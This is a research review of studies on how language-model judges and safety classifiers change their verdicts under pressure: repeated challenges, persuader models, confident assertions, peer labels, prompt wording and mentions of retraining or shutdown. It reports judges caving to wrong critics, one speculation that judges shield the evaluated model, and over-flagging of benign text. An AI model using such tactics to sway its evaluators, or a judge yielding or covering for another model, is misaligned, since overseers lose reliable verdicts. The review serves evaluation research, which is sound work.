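After one message, a counterargument changed 19 percent of two-way verdicts across all six datasets, compared with 14 percent for a message that expressed doubt without giving reasons. When the messages were repeated, doubt changed more verdicts than the counterargument. Many of the later changes may therefore come from asking the judge repeatedly, whatever the challenger says.

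According to the study's summary, judges changed 25 to 71 percent of their verdicts under scripted pressure and 62 to 91 percent under the persuader. These ranges appear to show variation across tasks, averaged over the nine judges, rather than across models. The 25 to 71 percent range matches the results for the consensus message on two-way verdicts, which had the least effect on toxic language and the most on AI-written text. Some scripted challenges had far less effect, such as the counterargument, which changed only 2 percent of scores on one safety dataset.

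The persuader's figures are also high because three models took turns in the role, and an item counted as changed if any of them succeeded. On average, a single persuader changed 54.5 percent of two-way verdicts and 44.5 percent of scores.

The judges' noise floors ranged from 2 to 9 percent, averaged over exact repeats, repeats with a random string added to the instructions, and changes in the order of two arguments. GPT-5 changed 32 percent of its verdicts after one scripted message, while Gemini 3.1 Pro changed 7 percent, barely more than its noise floor. Claude Opus 4.6 had the lowest noise floor but changed 44 percent of its verdicts under sustained pressure. Only rerunning a judge on the same inputs would not reveal this weakness.

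The researchers deliberately chose hard items for most of the datasets. To see how much this mattered, they repeated the safe/unsafe test on 100 randomly chosen WildGuard items. The scripted challenges changed 12 to 20 percent of verdicts on these items, compared with 18 to 29 percent on the hard ones. The persuader changed about 70 percent of verdicts on both sets. At least on this dataset, then, choosing hard items made verdicts more likely to change under scripted challenges, but not under persistent, tailored argument.

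### Which way the verdicts moved

Five of the datasets have ground truth. On these, 56 to 63 percent of the changes under scripted pressure moved away from the ground truth, as did 70 percent of the changes under the persuader. For example, if a judge changes 20 of 100 safe/unsafe verdicts and 60 percent of the changes are from correct to incorrect, it loses 12 correct verdicts and gains 8, so its accuracy falls by 4 percentage points.

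The researchers conclude that the judges' tendency to agree outweighs any accurate reassessment. This doesn't quite follow from the figures. A judge that is initially right on 60 percent of the items and changes verdicts at random will also make 60 percent of its changes for the worse. We would have to compare these shares with the judges' initial accuracy to find out whether they could tell good challenges from bad ones.

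Across all tasks, binary verdicts tended to move toward the stricter option, such as "unsafe", while scores tended to move toward leniency. The researchers suggest that a score can drift in small steps, whereas a binary verdict must change all at once. This may explain why the two formats differ, but not why scores drift toward leniency.

The lean toward "unsafe" is also weaker in safety judging than the overall result suggests. The table shows the share of changes that went toward "unsafe" or "toxic", with averages across all six challenges.

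| Dataset | Two-way, counterargument | Two-way, consensus | Two-way, persuader | Two-way, average | Scores, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuard | 64% | 23% | 39% | 49% | 23% |
| AEGIS | 69% | 38% | 55% | 59% | 37% |
| HH-RLHF | 67% | 63% | 47% | 61% | 22% |
| ToxiGen | 56% | 59% | 38% | 50% | 28% |

On WildGuard and ToxiGen, binary verdicts changed in each direction about equally often. Much of the overall lean toward stricter verdicts comes from the political tasks, where 86 to 88 percent of changes in binary verdicts went toward the stricter option. A single critic's counterargument moved verdicts mainly toward "unsafe" on all four datasets in the table, but the consensus message and the persuader did not shift verdicts in a consistent direction.

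These shares also depend on the judges' first verdicts, because the challenger always argued against them. A judge that initially calls most items safe will make most of its changes toward "unsafe", even if it is equally easy to sway in either direction. The results therefore neither confirm nor contradict Hu and Qu's finding that judges adopt "unsafe" from their peers more readily than "safe".

### The same rebuttal as a reply and as a rival answer

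The judges in *Jagged Judges* had already given their verdicts when they were challenged. Kim and Khashabi (2025), in *Challenging the Evaluator*, tested whether this matters. They gave eight models multiple-choice questions on subjects such as medicine, logic and common sense, and kept questions on which a second model had chosen a different answer. They selected these so that the first model was right about half the time and the second was right the rest of the time.

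The first model then saw the other model's full reasoning in one of two ways. In the follow-up version, the reasoning arrived as the user's next message. In the side-by-side version, a single prompt contained both answers and asked which was more accurate. The averages for the eight models are:

| | Follow-up | Side by side |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers abandoned for the rebuttal | 45% | 31% |
| Wrong answers corrected | 66% | 56% |
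| Difference (points) | 21 | 25 |

The difference in the last row measures how well a model distinguishes good rebuttals from bad ones. It was only slightly better when the models saw both answers side by side, but they abandoned far fewer right answers. Llama 3.3 70B abandoned 80 percent of its right answers in the follow-up and 43 percent side by side. Only GPT-4o mini adopted the rebuttal more often side by side.

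Kim and Khashabi attribute the gap to conversational framing. A follow-up looks like feedback from a user, whom models tend to agree with, while a comparison has no user to please. Their experiment shows that the framing matters but doesn't isolate the reason. One possible clue is that the models seldom apologised for their first answer in the transcripts and instead altered or discarded their earlier reasoning to fit the rebuttal.

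For debates about harm, the result suggests that a judge should read the response, the accusation and the defence together before giving a verdict. If someone disputes the verdict, a fresh judge should compare the two positions without knowing which one the first judge took. This is also consistent with Ma and colleagues' finding that verdicts became less stable after a judge debated a critic. Comparing the positions side by side only reduces the problem, because models still abandoned almost a third of their right answers in that version.

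### Confident and polite critics

A critic may not need an argument at all. Kim and Khashabi also tried shorter follow-ups, and the models adopted the critic's answer at very different rates:

| Follow-up message | Critic's answer adopted |
|---|---|
| Formal request to assess the critic's answer, no reasoning | 24% |
| Formal request to assess the critic's full reasoning | 56% |
| "Are you sure? I think the answer is C." | 54% |
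| "The answer should be C." | 85% |

In the formal messages, more reasoning made the critic more persuasive, even when the reasoning was wrong. But the flat assertion in the last row persuaded the models more often than a complete argument did. It made them abandon 76 percent of their right answers, and they were worse at telling good challenges from bad ones than when they saw the full reasoning.

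Kim and Khashabi attribute the result to the casual, assertive style. However, the formal messages also included an instruction to consider the model's own earlier analysis, and the assertion did not. A model might also treat "The answer should be C" as an instruction about what to write. The result makes it plausible that "This response is harmful" could sway a judge without any reasons, but calling a response harmful is very different from calling a quiz answer wrong.

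*RAudit* (Chang and Geng, 2026) compared polite critics with authoritative ones. One model solved a problem, then a second model that didn't know the right answer checked whether the steps supported the conclusion. The first model could then revise its work.

In one test, the researchers added a confident but wrong hint to arithmetic problems. Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 99.4 percent of the problems without the hint and 95.4 percent with it. Its accuracy was 94.4 percent after a polite critique and 98.0 percent after an authoritative one. On questions about cause and effect, which are more open to dispute, four of the five models abandoned a larger share of their right answers after an authoritative critique than after a polite one, by 8 to 15 percentage points. Three of those four also corrected more of their wrong answers, so the authoritative tone mostly made them change their answers more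 often, whether right or wrong.

The critics differed in content as well as tone. In one of the paper's examples, the polite critic praises the model's calculations and then suggests that the wrong hint may point to a missing fee. The model then invents the fee. In another example, an authoritative critic points out that the working gives 45 but the conclusion is 50. Politeness may have had little to do with the difference between these examples, which lies in the content of the criticism.

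The measured rates also depend on the grader. When GPT-5.2 replaced GPT-4o as the grader of the same cause-and-effect responses, the share of right answers that Claude had apparently abandoned rose from 17 to 33 percent. These are all older models, and the critics accused them of bad reasoning, never of causing harm.

### Charges against the argument and against the speaker

The best reply to an accusation depends on whether it targets the response or its author. An author can use chemistry to answer a critic who says "This cleaning advice could poison someone", but not one who says "The author wants people to get hurt".

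Gajewska and colleagues' study of presidential debates distinguishes three replies to a character attack: evidence that the charge is false (a rebuttal), a denial that the charge supports the attacker's conclusion (an undercutter), and an attack on the attacker's own character (a counterattack). A candidate accused of lacking the stamina to be president could cite a busy travel record (a rebuttal) or call the accuser a corrupt liar (a counterattack).

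In 97 real exchanges, the candidates used rebuttals 59 percent of the time and counterattacks 32 percent. Five language models in the role of generic debaters answered the same attacks with rebuttals 67 percent of the time and counterattacks 15 percent. Gajewska and colleagues attribute the models' restraint to safety training, and note that the models' counterattacks were often abusive. A model that faces a false charge of bigotry will therefore probably defend itself on the facts. The study does not show whether this works, because no one judged who won the exchanges.

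An accused party can also appeal to the judge's emotions, and this sometimes backfires. Wu (2026), in *When Does Defendant Statement Matter?*, had 20 models play jurors in 500 invented criminal cases. Each model decided the case with and without a statement of about 15 sentences in which the defendant pleaded for sympathy, expressed remorse or justified the act. A legal expert had ranked the possible verdicts by severity from 0 (not guilty) to 15.

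The statement left 68 to 86 percent of verdicts unchanged, depending on the model. On average it made 15 of the 20 models harsher and the other five milder, but the shifts were small, from 0.59 points harsher for Qwen3 to 0.55 points milder for Gemini 3 Flash. Claude Opus 4.6 gave a harsher verdict in 13.7 percent of cases and a milder one in 7.9 percent. Some of these changes are presumably noise, particularly for models whose verdicts became harsher and milder about equally often.

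When Wu compared statements of different emotional strength, the more moving ones led to milder verdicts in a modest majority of models, so emotion may not be what hurt the defendants. The jurors' explanations suggest other causes, such as inconsistencies in the statement or expressions of regret that the jurors took as an admission of guilt. An author who answers "Your reply is dangerous" with "I'm so sorry, I never meant to hurt anyone" might similarly seem to concede the charge.

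Nearly all the models playing jurors were also more lenient when the defendant's background matched the juror's politics. An accusation against the speaker could exploit this partiality, since it directs attention to the person and away from the evidence. In the earlier experiment, Llama 3.1 8B lowered its scores even for school arithmetic when a note called the author an extremist. This suggests that judges without an assigned personality are vulnerable too.

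### Can a judge benefit from a critic without believing false charges?

Critics also catch real faults, so a judge that ignored them would lose useful information. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, measured both sides of this trade-off on programming problems and visual logic puzzles, where a computer can check the answers. A strong model proposed a solution and argued for it. A critic, played by the same model, then agreed or disagreed, and a weaker model judged whether the solution was correct. In the comparison condition, the judge saw only the proposer's solution and argument.

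The critic improved the judge's verdicts in three of five combinations of models, by 14 to 16 points on a measure that gives equal weight to identifying right and wrong solutions. It made no detectable difference in the other two. With simpler instructions, one of the three gains fell from 14 to 7 points.

Where the critic helped, judges accepted wrong solutions 7 to 10 percentage points less often and rejected right ones about as often as before. Most of the critics' mistakes were endorsements of wrong solutions. They rarely misled judges with false charges, probably because they were not required to object, unlike a debater assigned to attack the other side.

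According to Elasky and colleagues, a critic is useful only if it is better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones and the judge checks its claims. The judge gpt-oss-20b failed the second condition. It worked through the solution itself in 67 to 82 percent of its correct verdicts without a critic, but in only 16 to 31 percent with one. When it had a critic, it mostly summarised what the critic had said. Its accuracy didn't suffer, since the critic was about as accurate as the judge, but a dishonest critic could presumably have misled it.

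A critic also helps less as the judge improves. In one combination, the gain from the critic fell from 14 points to 3 when a larger model replaced the judge, because the new judge could find more of the faults on its own.

Penalising critics for unfounded objections might restrain them, but Elasky and colleagues did not train their critics, so their results don't show whether it would. They did test a related rule for the judge, which had to find a specific input that made a program fail before calling the program wrong. They removed this rule together with three other sceptical instructions. Without the four instructions, one judge improved by about 8 points when it had no critic and by at most about 1 point when it had a critic. The instructions had apparently encouraged this judge to invent failing inputs, often with arithmetic mistakes. Another judge, gpt-oss-20b, did worse without the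 instructions, partly because more of its verdicts were in an unreadable format.

Demanding evidence can lead a judge to fabricate it. In safety judging, the equivalent rule would require the critic to quote the passage it considers harmful and say whom it could hurt and how. The judge can easily check the quotation, but it cannot test the alleged harm by running it, as it could with a program.

Vague standards also allow charges that are true but don't show a fault in the response. Elasky and colleagues found ambiguous specifications in 552 of the 1,140 tasks in a popular programming benchmark. One task asked for a series of dates that included both ends of a range. The range from 1 to 10 January contains ten days, but the hidden test required nine, so a critic could truthfully say that a sensible program would fail it. A safety policy that bans "offensive" content probably allows even more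 charges of this kind.

The experiments also suggest that a critic needs to speak only once. In the combinations where the critic helped, judges who read only its opening statement agreed with judges who read the full debate 94 to 99 percent of the time. Limiting critics to one statement would prevent the persistence that made the persuader in *Jagged Judges* so effective. When the critic alleges harm, though, the accused should have a chance to reply, since the judge may not be able to check the charge on its own.

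### The missing experiment

None of these six studies tests a debater who calls the other side harmful or offensive without giving reasons. In *Jagged Judges*, every challenge that states a verdict also argues for it, so the effect of the verdict can't be separated from the effect of the argument. Kim and Khashabi tested bare assertions, but only about quiz answers. The critics in the experiments by Chang and Geng and by Elasky and colleagues disputed reasoning or correctness. Wu varied the defendant's statement while keeping the accusation fixed.

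A direct test could start from finished debates on factual questions with known answers. The experimenter would add one sentence to the end of one debater's last statement and leave everything else unchanged:

| Target | Bare charge | Charge with a reason |
|---|---|---|
| The argument | "My opponent's argument is offensive." | "My opponent's argument is offensive because it mocks disabled people." |
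| The speaker | "My opponent is a bigot." | "My opponent is a bigot who has mocked disabled people before." |

The debates would contain nothing to support these charges. As in the test proposed for harm labels, the control would be a neutral sentence of similar length, such as "My opponent's argument has three parts".

The accuser should defend the right answer in half the debates and the wrong one in the other half. If accusations of harm help accusers win more often only when they are right, the judge may be using the accusation to decide cases where it already leaned toward the accuser. If accusations also help accusers who are wrong, they are causing the judge to reach wrong verdicts. Presenting the accusation with the rest of the debate in some trials, and as a challenge to the judge's first verdict in others, would test whether Kim and Khashabi's result also holds for accusations of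 harm.

The effect could also be negative, if the judge holds a baseless insult against the debater who made it.

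## Why a harm label might move a judge

Six simulated peers who call a benign text unsafe can reverse most judges' verdicts, but a warning written into a reply rarely reverses one. At least five explanations could explain why a harm label influences a judge, and they lead to different predictions.

| Explanation | Assumption | Prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Costs | Safety training has made a false alarm seem cheaper than a miss. | Judges follow "unsafe" more readily than "safe", and higher stakes make them stricter. |
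| Word association | The judge has learned which words tend to go with unsafe text. | Any talk of danger makes "unsafe" more likely, whoever wrote it. |
| Compliance | Training has taught the judge to agree with whoever spoke last. | Judges follow "safe" as readily as "unsafe". |
| Evidence | The judge assumes that reviewers know something. | More reviewers have more influence, and clear cases hardly change. |
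| Response scale | The answer format determines how much of a small shift is visible. | Verdicts and scores move by different amounts. |

Several of these could be true at once, even of the same judge.

### Sensitivity and criterion

A judge that flags more texts after seeing a label may have become better at spotting harm, or it may just flag more of everything. Signal detection theory separates the two. It assumes that the judge finds some amount of evidence of harm in each text and says "unsafe" when that amount passes a threshold. Sensitivity, written d′, is how far apart harmful and benign texts lie on this scale of evidence. The criterion, c, is the position of the threshold. *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026) gives the standard formulas:

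d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

c = −½ × [z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate)]

The hit rate is the share of harmful texts judged unsafe, or 100 percent minus the miss rate. The function z converts a rate into a position on the standard bell curve, so 50 percent becomes 0, 84 percent about 1 and 16 percent about −1. A judge that guesses has a d′ of 0, and a judge with a lower c returns "unsafe" more readily.

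In this invented example, a judge labels 100 harmful and 100 benign texts, first as they are and then with "A reviewer flagged this as unsafe" above each one. The last three rows are alternative outcomes.

| Invented figures | Harmful texts judged unsafe | Benign texts judged unsafe | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No label | 80 | 20 | 1.68 | 0.00 |
| With label, outcome A | 90 | 34 | 1.69 | −0.43 |
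| With label, outcome B | 90 | 10 | 2.56 | 0.00 |
| With label, outcome C | 66 | 34 | 0.82 | 0.00 |

In outcome A, the judge flags everything more readily but is no better at telling harmful texts from benign ones. In B it gets better at this, perhaps because the label made it read more closely, and in C it gets worse. An experimenter who labelled only the harmful texts could not distinguish A from B, because both would produce 90 hits. Labelling only the benign texts would make A and C look the same. The experimenter therefore has to label both kinds of text.

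*FearCaut-Qwen* (2026), a study of a model that assesses building damage, points out that a model can gain accuracy just by flagging more cases when a benchmark contains many severe ones. Higher accuracy therefore doesn't rule out a bias toward flagging.

Hu and Qu's main results can't be used for this calculation, because the peers in their experiment called every benign item unsafe and every harmful item safe. The average rates would give a d′ of about 1.2 when peers were silent and −0.4 when they were wrong, which would suggest that the judges had begun to confuse harmful items with benign ones. But any judge that followed labels that were always wrong would show a similar drop. The three datasets on which peers also gave correct labels would allow a proper comparison.

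### What context usually changes

Gupta and Tanwisuth (2026), in *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*, applied signal detection to 13 models' refusals. They counted refusing an unsafe request as a hit and refusing a safe one as a false alarm. They kept the requests the same and varied the system prompt (a developer's standing instructions to a model), which set one of eight priorities at one of three levels of clarity.

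Models prompted to prioritise refusing harmful requests had an average criterion of 0.30, compared with 0.55 when prompted to favour direct answers. All 13 models shifted in this direction. At a d′ of 2.4, which is close to the average, the shift means that a model refuses 82 percent of unsafe requests instead of 74, and 7 percent of safe ones instead of 4. Sensitivity changed less, from 2.46 with the direct-answer prompts to 2.25 with prompts to rely on evidence. With other factors set aside, the choice of priority explained 29 percent of the variation in the criterion and 8 percent in sensitivity. Clearer instructions also lowered the criterion, from 0.51 to 0.36, without reliably changing sensitivity.

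Refusing is different from judging, though, since a model may classify a request as harmful and still comply. The three frontier models were also tested on only 28 to 30 requests each.

*Beyond Accuracy* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern in judges. Five models decided whether to accept an assistant's restaurant recommendations, half of which broke one of the user's requirements. Some recommendations came with a step-by-step account of the checks the assistant claimed to have made. When the customer reviews in the prompt didn't name the restaurant they described, this account raised the share of good recommendations that judges rejected from 39 to 60 percent. The judges rejected almost every bad recommendation with or without the account. The criterion fell from −0.94 to −1.59, a shift toward rejecting, while d′, which measures how well judges tell good recommendations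 from bad, stayed between about 2.3 and 2.7. Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7 changed much less than the three open models.

All of these accounts gave reasons to accept the recommendation, but they made the judges more likely to reject it. A message can therefore shift the criterion in the opposite direction from the one intended. Chen and colleagues suggest that a longer account contains more claims to verify, and that some judges treat anything they can't confirm as wrong. A harm label could similarly raise suspicion without persuading the judge that the label is correct.

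### Does a false alarm seem cheaper than a miss?

The explanation based on costs generalises the earlier example of a platform that considers a miss four times as bad as a false alarm. A judge should say "unsafe" when:

probability of harm > cost of a false alarm ÷ (cost of a false alarm + cost of a miss)

Chen and colleagues calculated that the stricter verdicts in their experiment would be worth the extra false alarms only if a miss were about 15 times as bad as a false alarm. At that ratio, the threshold falls from that platform's 20 percent to about 6 percent. A model trained mainly to avoid harm might act as if misses were that much worse everywhere, so that even weak evidence from a label would be enough to cross the threshold.

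Hu and Qu's judges adopted "unsafe" 75 percent of the time and "safe" 17 percent of the time, as this explanation predicts. But a low threshold for saying "unsafe" would produce some of that gap even if both labels had equal influence. When their peers were silent, the judges in this comparison said "unsafe" three times as often as "safe", so the same number of reversals makes up a much larger share of the "safe" verdicts. Switches to "unsafe" outnumbered switches to "safe" by only about 1.5 to 1.

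If judges give misses this much weight, they should become stricter when more is at stake. Gupta, Nair and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Context Over Content* with three open judges and 1,520 replies ranging from plainly safe to plainly harmful. They added a sentence to the system prompt saying that models with low scores would be retrained, that they would be permanently shut down, or that models with high safety scores would be released to millions of users. The release condition is the best test, because a harm the judge missed would reach more people.

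The judges instead became slightly more lenient on average under all three versions. The largest shift on HarmBench, a benchmark of harmful requests, came from a 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, which flagged 33.1 percent of borderline harmful replies without the sentence and 23.3 percent when the sentence mentioned the release.

That case is exceptional. Gupta and colleagues report average shifts of 2.2 to 3.5 points, but their detailed results average 2.7 points on HarmBench and only 0.5 on WildGuard, the other safety benchmark. Verdicts became more lenient in 46 of the 72 combinations of judge, benchmark, kind of reply and consequence, became stricter in 16 and stayed the same in 10. DeepSeek-R1 ran at a temperature of 0.6, so some of its shifts may be noise.

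The criterion seems to have moved here too. When the prompt mentioned retraining, Qwen2.5-72B flagged fewer borderline harmful replies on HarmBench (32.7 percent instead of 38.7) and fewer safe ones (7.3 percent instead of 10). At these rates, d′ stays at about 1.0 and c rises from 0.78 to 0.95.

Gupta and colleagues speculate that training has taught models to avoid conflict whenever an evaluation seems important. The judges may also have been protecting the other model, but this doesn't explain why they became lenient when it might be released. A search of DeepSeek-R1's written reasoning found no words about the consequences, so that reasoning doesn't help decide between these explanations.

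Judges can also fail to become stricter when a policy requires it. Alloula and colleagues gave 13 judges two altered definitions of safety. One counted any mention of a sensitive topic as unsafe, even the question "Where can I find resources on self-harm?" The other allowed all mentions of self-harm but banned all sexual content. The new definitions required changes to more than 15 percent of verdicts on prompts in four languages, but the judges changed about 5 percent. If the judges were simply overcautious, they should have adopted the stricter definition easily.

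A longer list of rules can even make judges more lenient. In *Aligning Judge Models to Be Logically Consistent Multi-Rule Interpreters*, Liao, Nadeem and colleagues describe a reply that recommended melatonin for a 10-year-old without suggesting a visit to a doctor. When Claude Haiku 5.5 checked the reply against only a rule on regulated advice, it found a violation, but it found none when that rule was part of a larger set. Every model they tested became more inconsistent as the set grew, nearly always because it was more lenient with the full set.

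The explanation based on stakes could still hold in a narrower form, despite these results. Some judges may start with a low threshold for "unsafe" that neither higher stakes nor a new policy lowers further. If so, we need a separate explanation for why a peer's label would lower it.

### Words that go with unsafe text

Alloula and colleagues also replaced the verdicts "SAFE" and "UNSAFE" with the class numbers 1 and 2 and removed mentions of safety from the definitions, which otherwise stayed the same. Judges were then more than twice as likely to change a verdict when a changed definition required it. This suggests that the words themselves trigger a boundary learned in training.

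An absurd rule that counted only texts about ball sports as unsafe had a similar effect. Most judges classified sports texts without a mistake, but the Claude models and Tiny Aya, a small model from Cohere, misclassified 15 to 45 percent of harmful prompts, which the rule permits.

A learned association of this kind could let the word "unsafe" in a label influence a judge regardless of who wrote the label. It would explain why the word "hateful" in a reported vote seemed to push one model toward that verdict even when most annotators had voted against it. However, the peers in Hu and Qu's study gave only the letter of the "unsafe" option, never the word itself, and alarming language inside refusals caused few false alarms. Word association therefore can't be the main reason peers influence judges, though it might add to their influence.

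To test whether association causes the preference for "unsafe", the peer experiment could be repeated with the options "class 1" and "class 2" and definitions that don't mention harm. If association is the cause, the preference should shrink.

### Agreeing with the speaker or learning from the label

A judge that simply complied with the last speaker would follow "safe" and "unsafe" equally often. The smaller of Hu and Qu's two Qwen models did almost exactly that, but Llama and Mistral followed "unsafe" far more often. Compliance fits better with Kim and Khashabi's finding that models gave up more right answers when a rebuttal came as a follow-up message than when the same rebuttal appeared in a side-by-side comparison. But compliance doesn't fully account for the effect of follow-up messages either, because the kind of message also mattered. In *Jagged Judges*, reports that three reviewers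 disagreed had the strongest effect of any challenge after one message, but the effect levelled off at around the fourth.

The idea that judges treat context as evidence has better support. Alloula and colleagues gave judges explanations of new slang that was probably unfamiliar to them. Relevant explanations improved accuracy by about 10 percent on a measure that combines false alarms and misses, while explanations taken from other prompts had little effect. Judges also changed their verdicts more often on prompts with rare words, which were presumably less familiar to them. A judge that uses evidence sensibly should behave this way.

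A judge may still give the evidence the wrong weight. In *Represented but misread*, Laubrock (2026) asked models whether a person or an AI wrote each of a set of German texts, telling them in one condition that 20 percent of the texts came from an AI and in another that 80 percent did. Going from 20 to 80 percent raises the prior odds of AI authorship from 1:4 to 4:1, a factor of 16. By Bayes' rule, the log-odds of answering "AI" should therefore rise by ln 16, or 2.77, for every text.

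Laubrock tested six models before and after the training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. Before training, the shift was 6 to 51 percent of the benchmark. After training, the shift was 1.3 to 3.9 times the benchmark in five of the six models, and it varied much more from text to text. Some of the increase came from the trained models giving more extreme answers in general. Stating the human share first instead of the AI share cut one model's shift from 10.65 to 5.61, still twice the benchmark. The stated share mainly moved the criterion, and its effects on sensitivity were small and inconsistent.

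No one has tested whether harm labels work in the same way. If they do, a judge could be right to treat a label as evidence and still give it far too much weight. In the earlier example, one flag from a reviewer with a likelihood ratio of 4 should raise a 10 percent probability of harm to 31 percent. A judge that gave the flag three times its proper weight would multiply the odds by 4 three times instead of once and reach 88 percent.

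Overweighting would explain why two anonymous peers could flip Llama's verdict on nearly every item, and why verdicts on benign items that had seemed harmless also flipped. It would explain why "unsafe" was more persuasive than "safe" only if judges also trust a reviewer who reports harm more than one who reports none. That extra trust would sometimes be reasonable, because a reviewer can point to harm in one sentence but must read everything to rule it out.

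### Moves that the answer format makes easier

A judge's verdict can flip even when its harm score hardly changes. The larger Qwen model scored the question about gutting a fish 3 out of 10 for harm both before and after it saw its peers' responses, but changed its verdict from safe to unsafe. Llama adopted "unsafe" every time its peers pushed for it, yet its average harm score for benign items rose by only 0.3 to 3.4 points, depending on the dataset. Mistral's average rose by 5.5 to 7.1 points.

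Mistral thus seems to have changed its assessment of the content, while Llama often copied the answer. But the harm scores are only indirect evidence of a judge's assessment, because a judge that has just answered "unsafe" may raise its score to match.

The format can also affect the direction of a shift. In *Jagged Judges*, two-way verdicts tended to become stricter and scores more lenient. But the format can't explain why a label has any influence. It determines only how much of that influence shows up in a particular experiment, so it complements the other four explanations.

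### The judge's instructions and character

If a judge's criterion is easy to move, details other than labels should move it too. Zhang (2026), in *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?*, wrote 12 versions of the instructions for one judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, all with the same definition of harm. The judge assessed six models' replies to 400 harmful requests. Depending on the version, it found 13.3 to 37.5 percent of DeepSeek V3's replies harmful. Rewording the instructions without changing their structure or their description of the judge's role moved this figure by up to 20.1 points. The percentage of GPT-4.1's replies judged harmful varied by at most 2.1 points across all 12 versions.

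The changes were mostly in copyright cases, where it is often debatable whether a paraphrase is harmful. The rate varied by 39.6 points for copyright, 4.3 for chemical and biological threats, and 0 for harassment. A shift in the judge's criterion would produce this pattern, because it changes only the verdicts on texts close to the threshold. However, Zhang had no human labels, so the results don't show which wording is best or whether sensitivity also changed.

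Because of these swings, a harm label that raises the rate of "unsafe" verdicts by 10 points under one set of instructions may have a very different effect under another, so experimenters should test it under several.

Training can also change how strict a judge is. *Does a model's character affect how it judges other models?* (Garg, 2026) found that language models trained to have different characters gave different scores to identical stories. The models favoured stories from their own character or model family only slightly. This makes it more plausible that safety training could change a judge's threshold for calling something harmful, although the study tested judgments of stories, not of safety.

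Laubrock's results suggest that a small amount of training can change a model's judgments in ways that are hard to predict. Adding 2,000 correctly labelled news texts to a model's training data made it better at judging whether a human or an AI wrote newspaper articles and textbook summaries. But it reversed the model's judgments on chat messages, where the model tended to mistake human messages for AI ones. A developer who corrects a judge's response to harm labels on one kind of text should therefore check other kinds too.

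The most direct test of the explanation based on the consequences of errors would compare versions of one model with and without safety training, using the same labels and texts. The version with safety training should have a lower criterion, or one that falls further when the label is "unsafe". If both versions respond identically, safety training is not the cause.

### Why peers might matter more than warnings

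Part of the difference between peers and warnings may come from the judges' starting false-alarm rates. Wrong peers raised the average rate from 56.5 to 87.5 percent, a shift of about one unit on the z scale. The same shift would raise a judge that starts at 2 percent to only 14 percent, an increase of 12 points instead of 31. This calculation is rough because it treats an average over six very different judges as if it were one judge.

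The refusals in *Style Over Substance* were easy cases that initially drew few false alarms, so even strongly biasing language would have had a limited effect. But the danger language made the judges flag at most 2.3 percent of the refusals they had previously judged correctly, so the low initial rate of false alarms probably doesn't explain the whole difference.

The rest of the reconciliation is inference. A peer's label is a verdict on the same question the judge has to answer, so the judge can copy it. A warning gives no verdict and only flags danger, which the judge can usually see from the text. If judges treat context as evidence, a label looks like a second reader's verdict, while a warning adds little. If they comply with speakers, they have more reason to follow a peer, who addresses the judge, than a warning, which is addressed to the user. Both explanations predict a larger effect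 from peers, whereas word association predicts many false alarms from warnings too.

The experiments also differed in ways unrelated to warnings or peers, any of which could have widened the gap. Most of the general-purpose judges that read the warnings had instructions saying that moralising does not make a reply unsafe. Hu and Qu's judges were mostly small models, and they received the label after giving a first verdict.

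Language inside a response can sometimes sway a judge strongly. With GPT-4 Turbo as the judge, a reply that opened with an apology won nearly every comparison against an otherwise identical reply. Pairwise comparison is the more sensitive format. The apology also included a claim that the chatbot had refused, which is closer to a verdict than a caution is.

An experiment could separate these possibilities by giving the same judges the sentence "This content is unsafe" at the end of the reply, in a line of metadata or in a reviewer's message. It would test each version on both benign and harmful texts, with a neutral sentence in the same place for comparison. If all three versions shift the criterion, c, equally, the contrast between warnings and peers comes from their wording or from the design of the experiments. If the reviewer's message shifts c most, the judge is responding to who attached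 the label.
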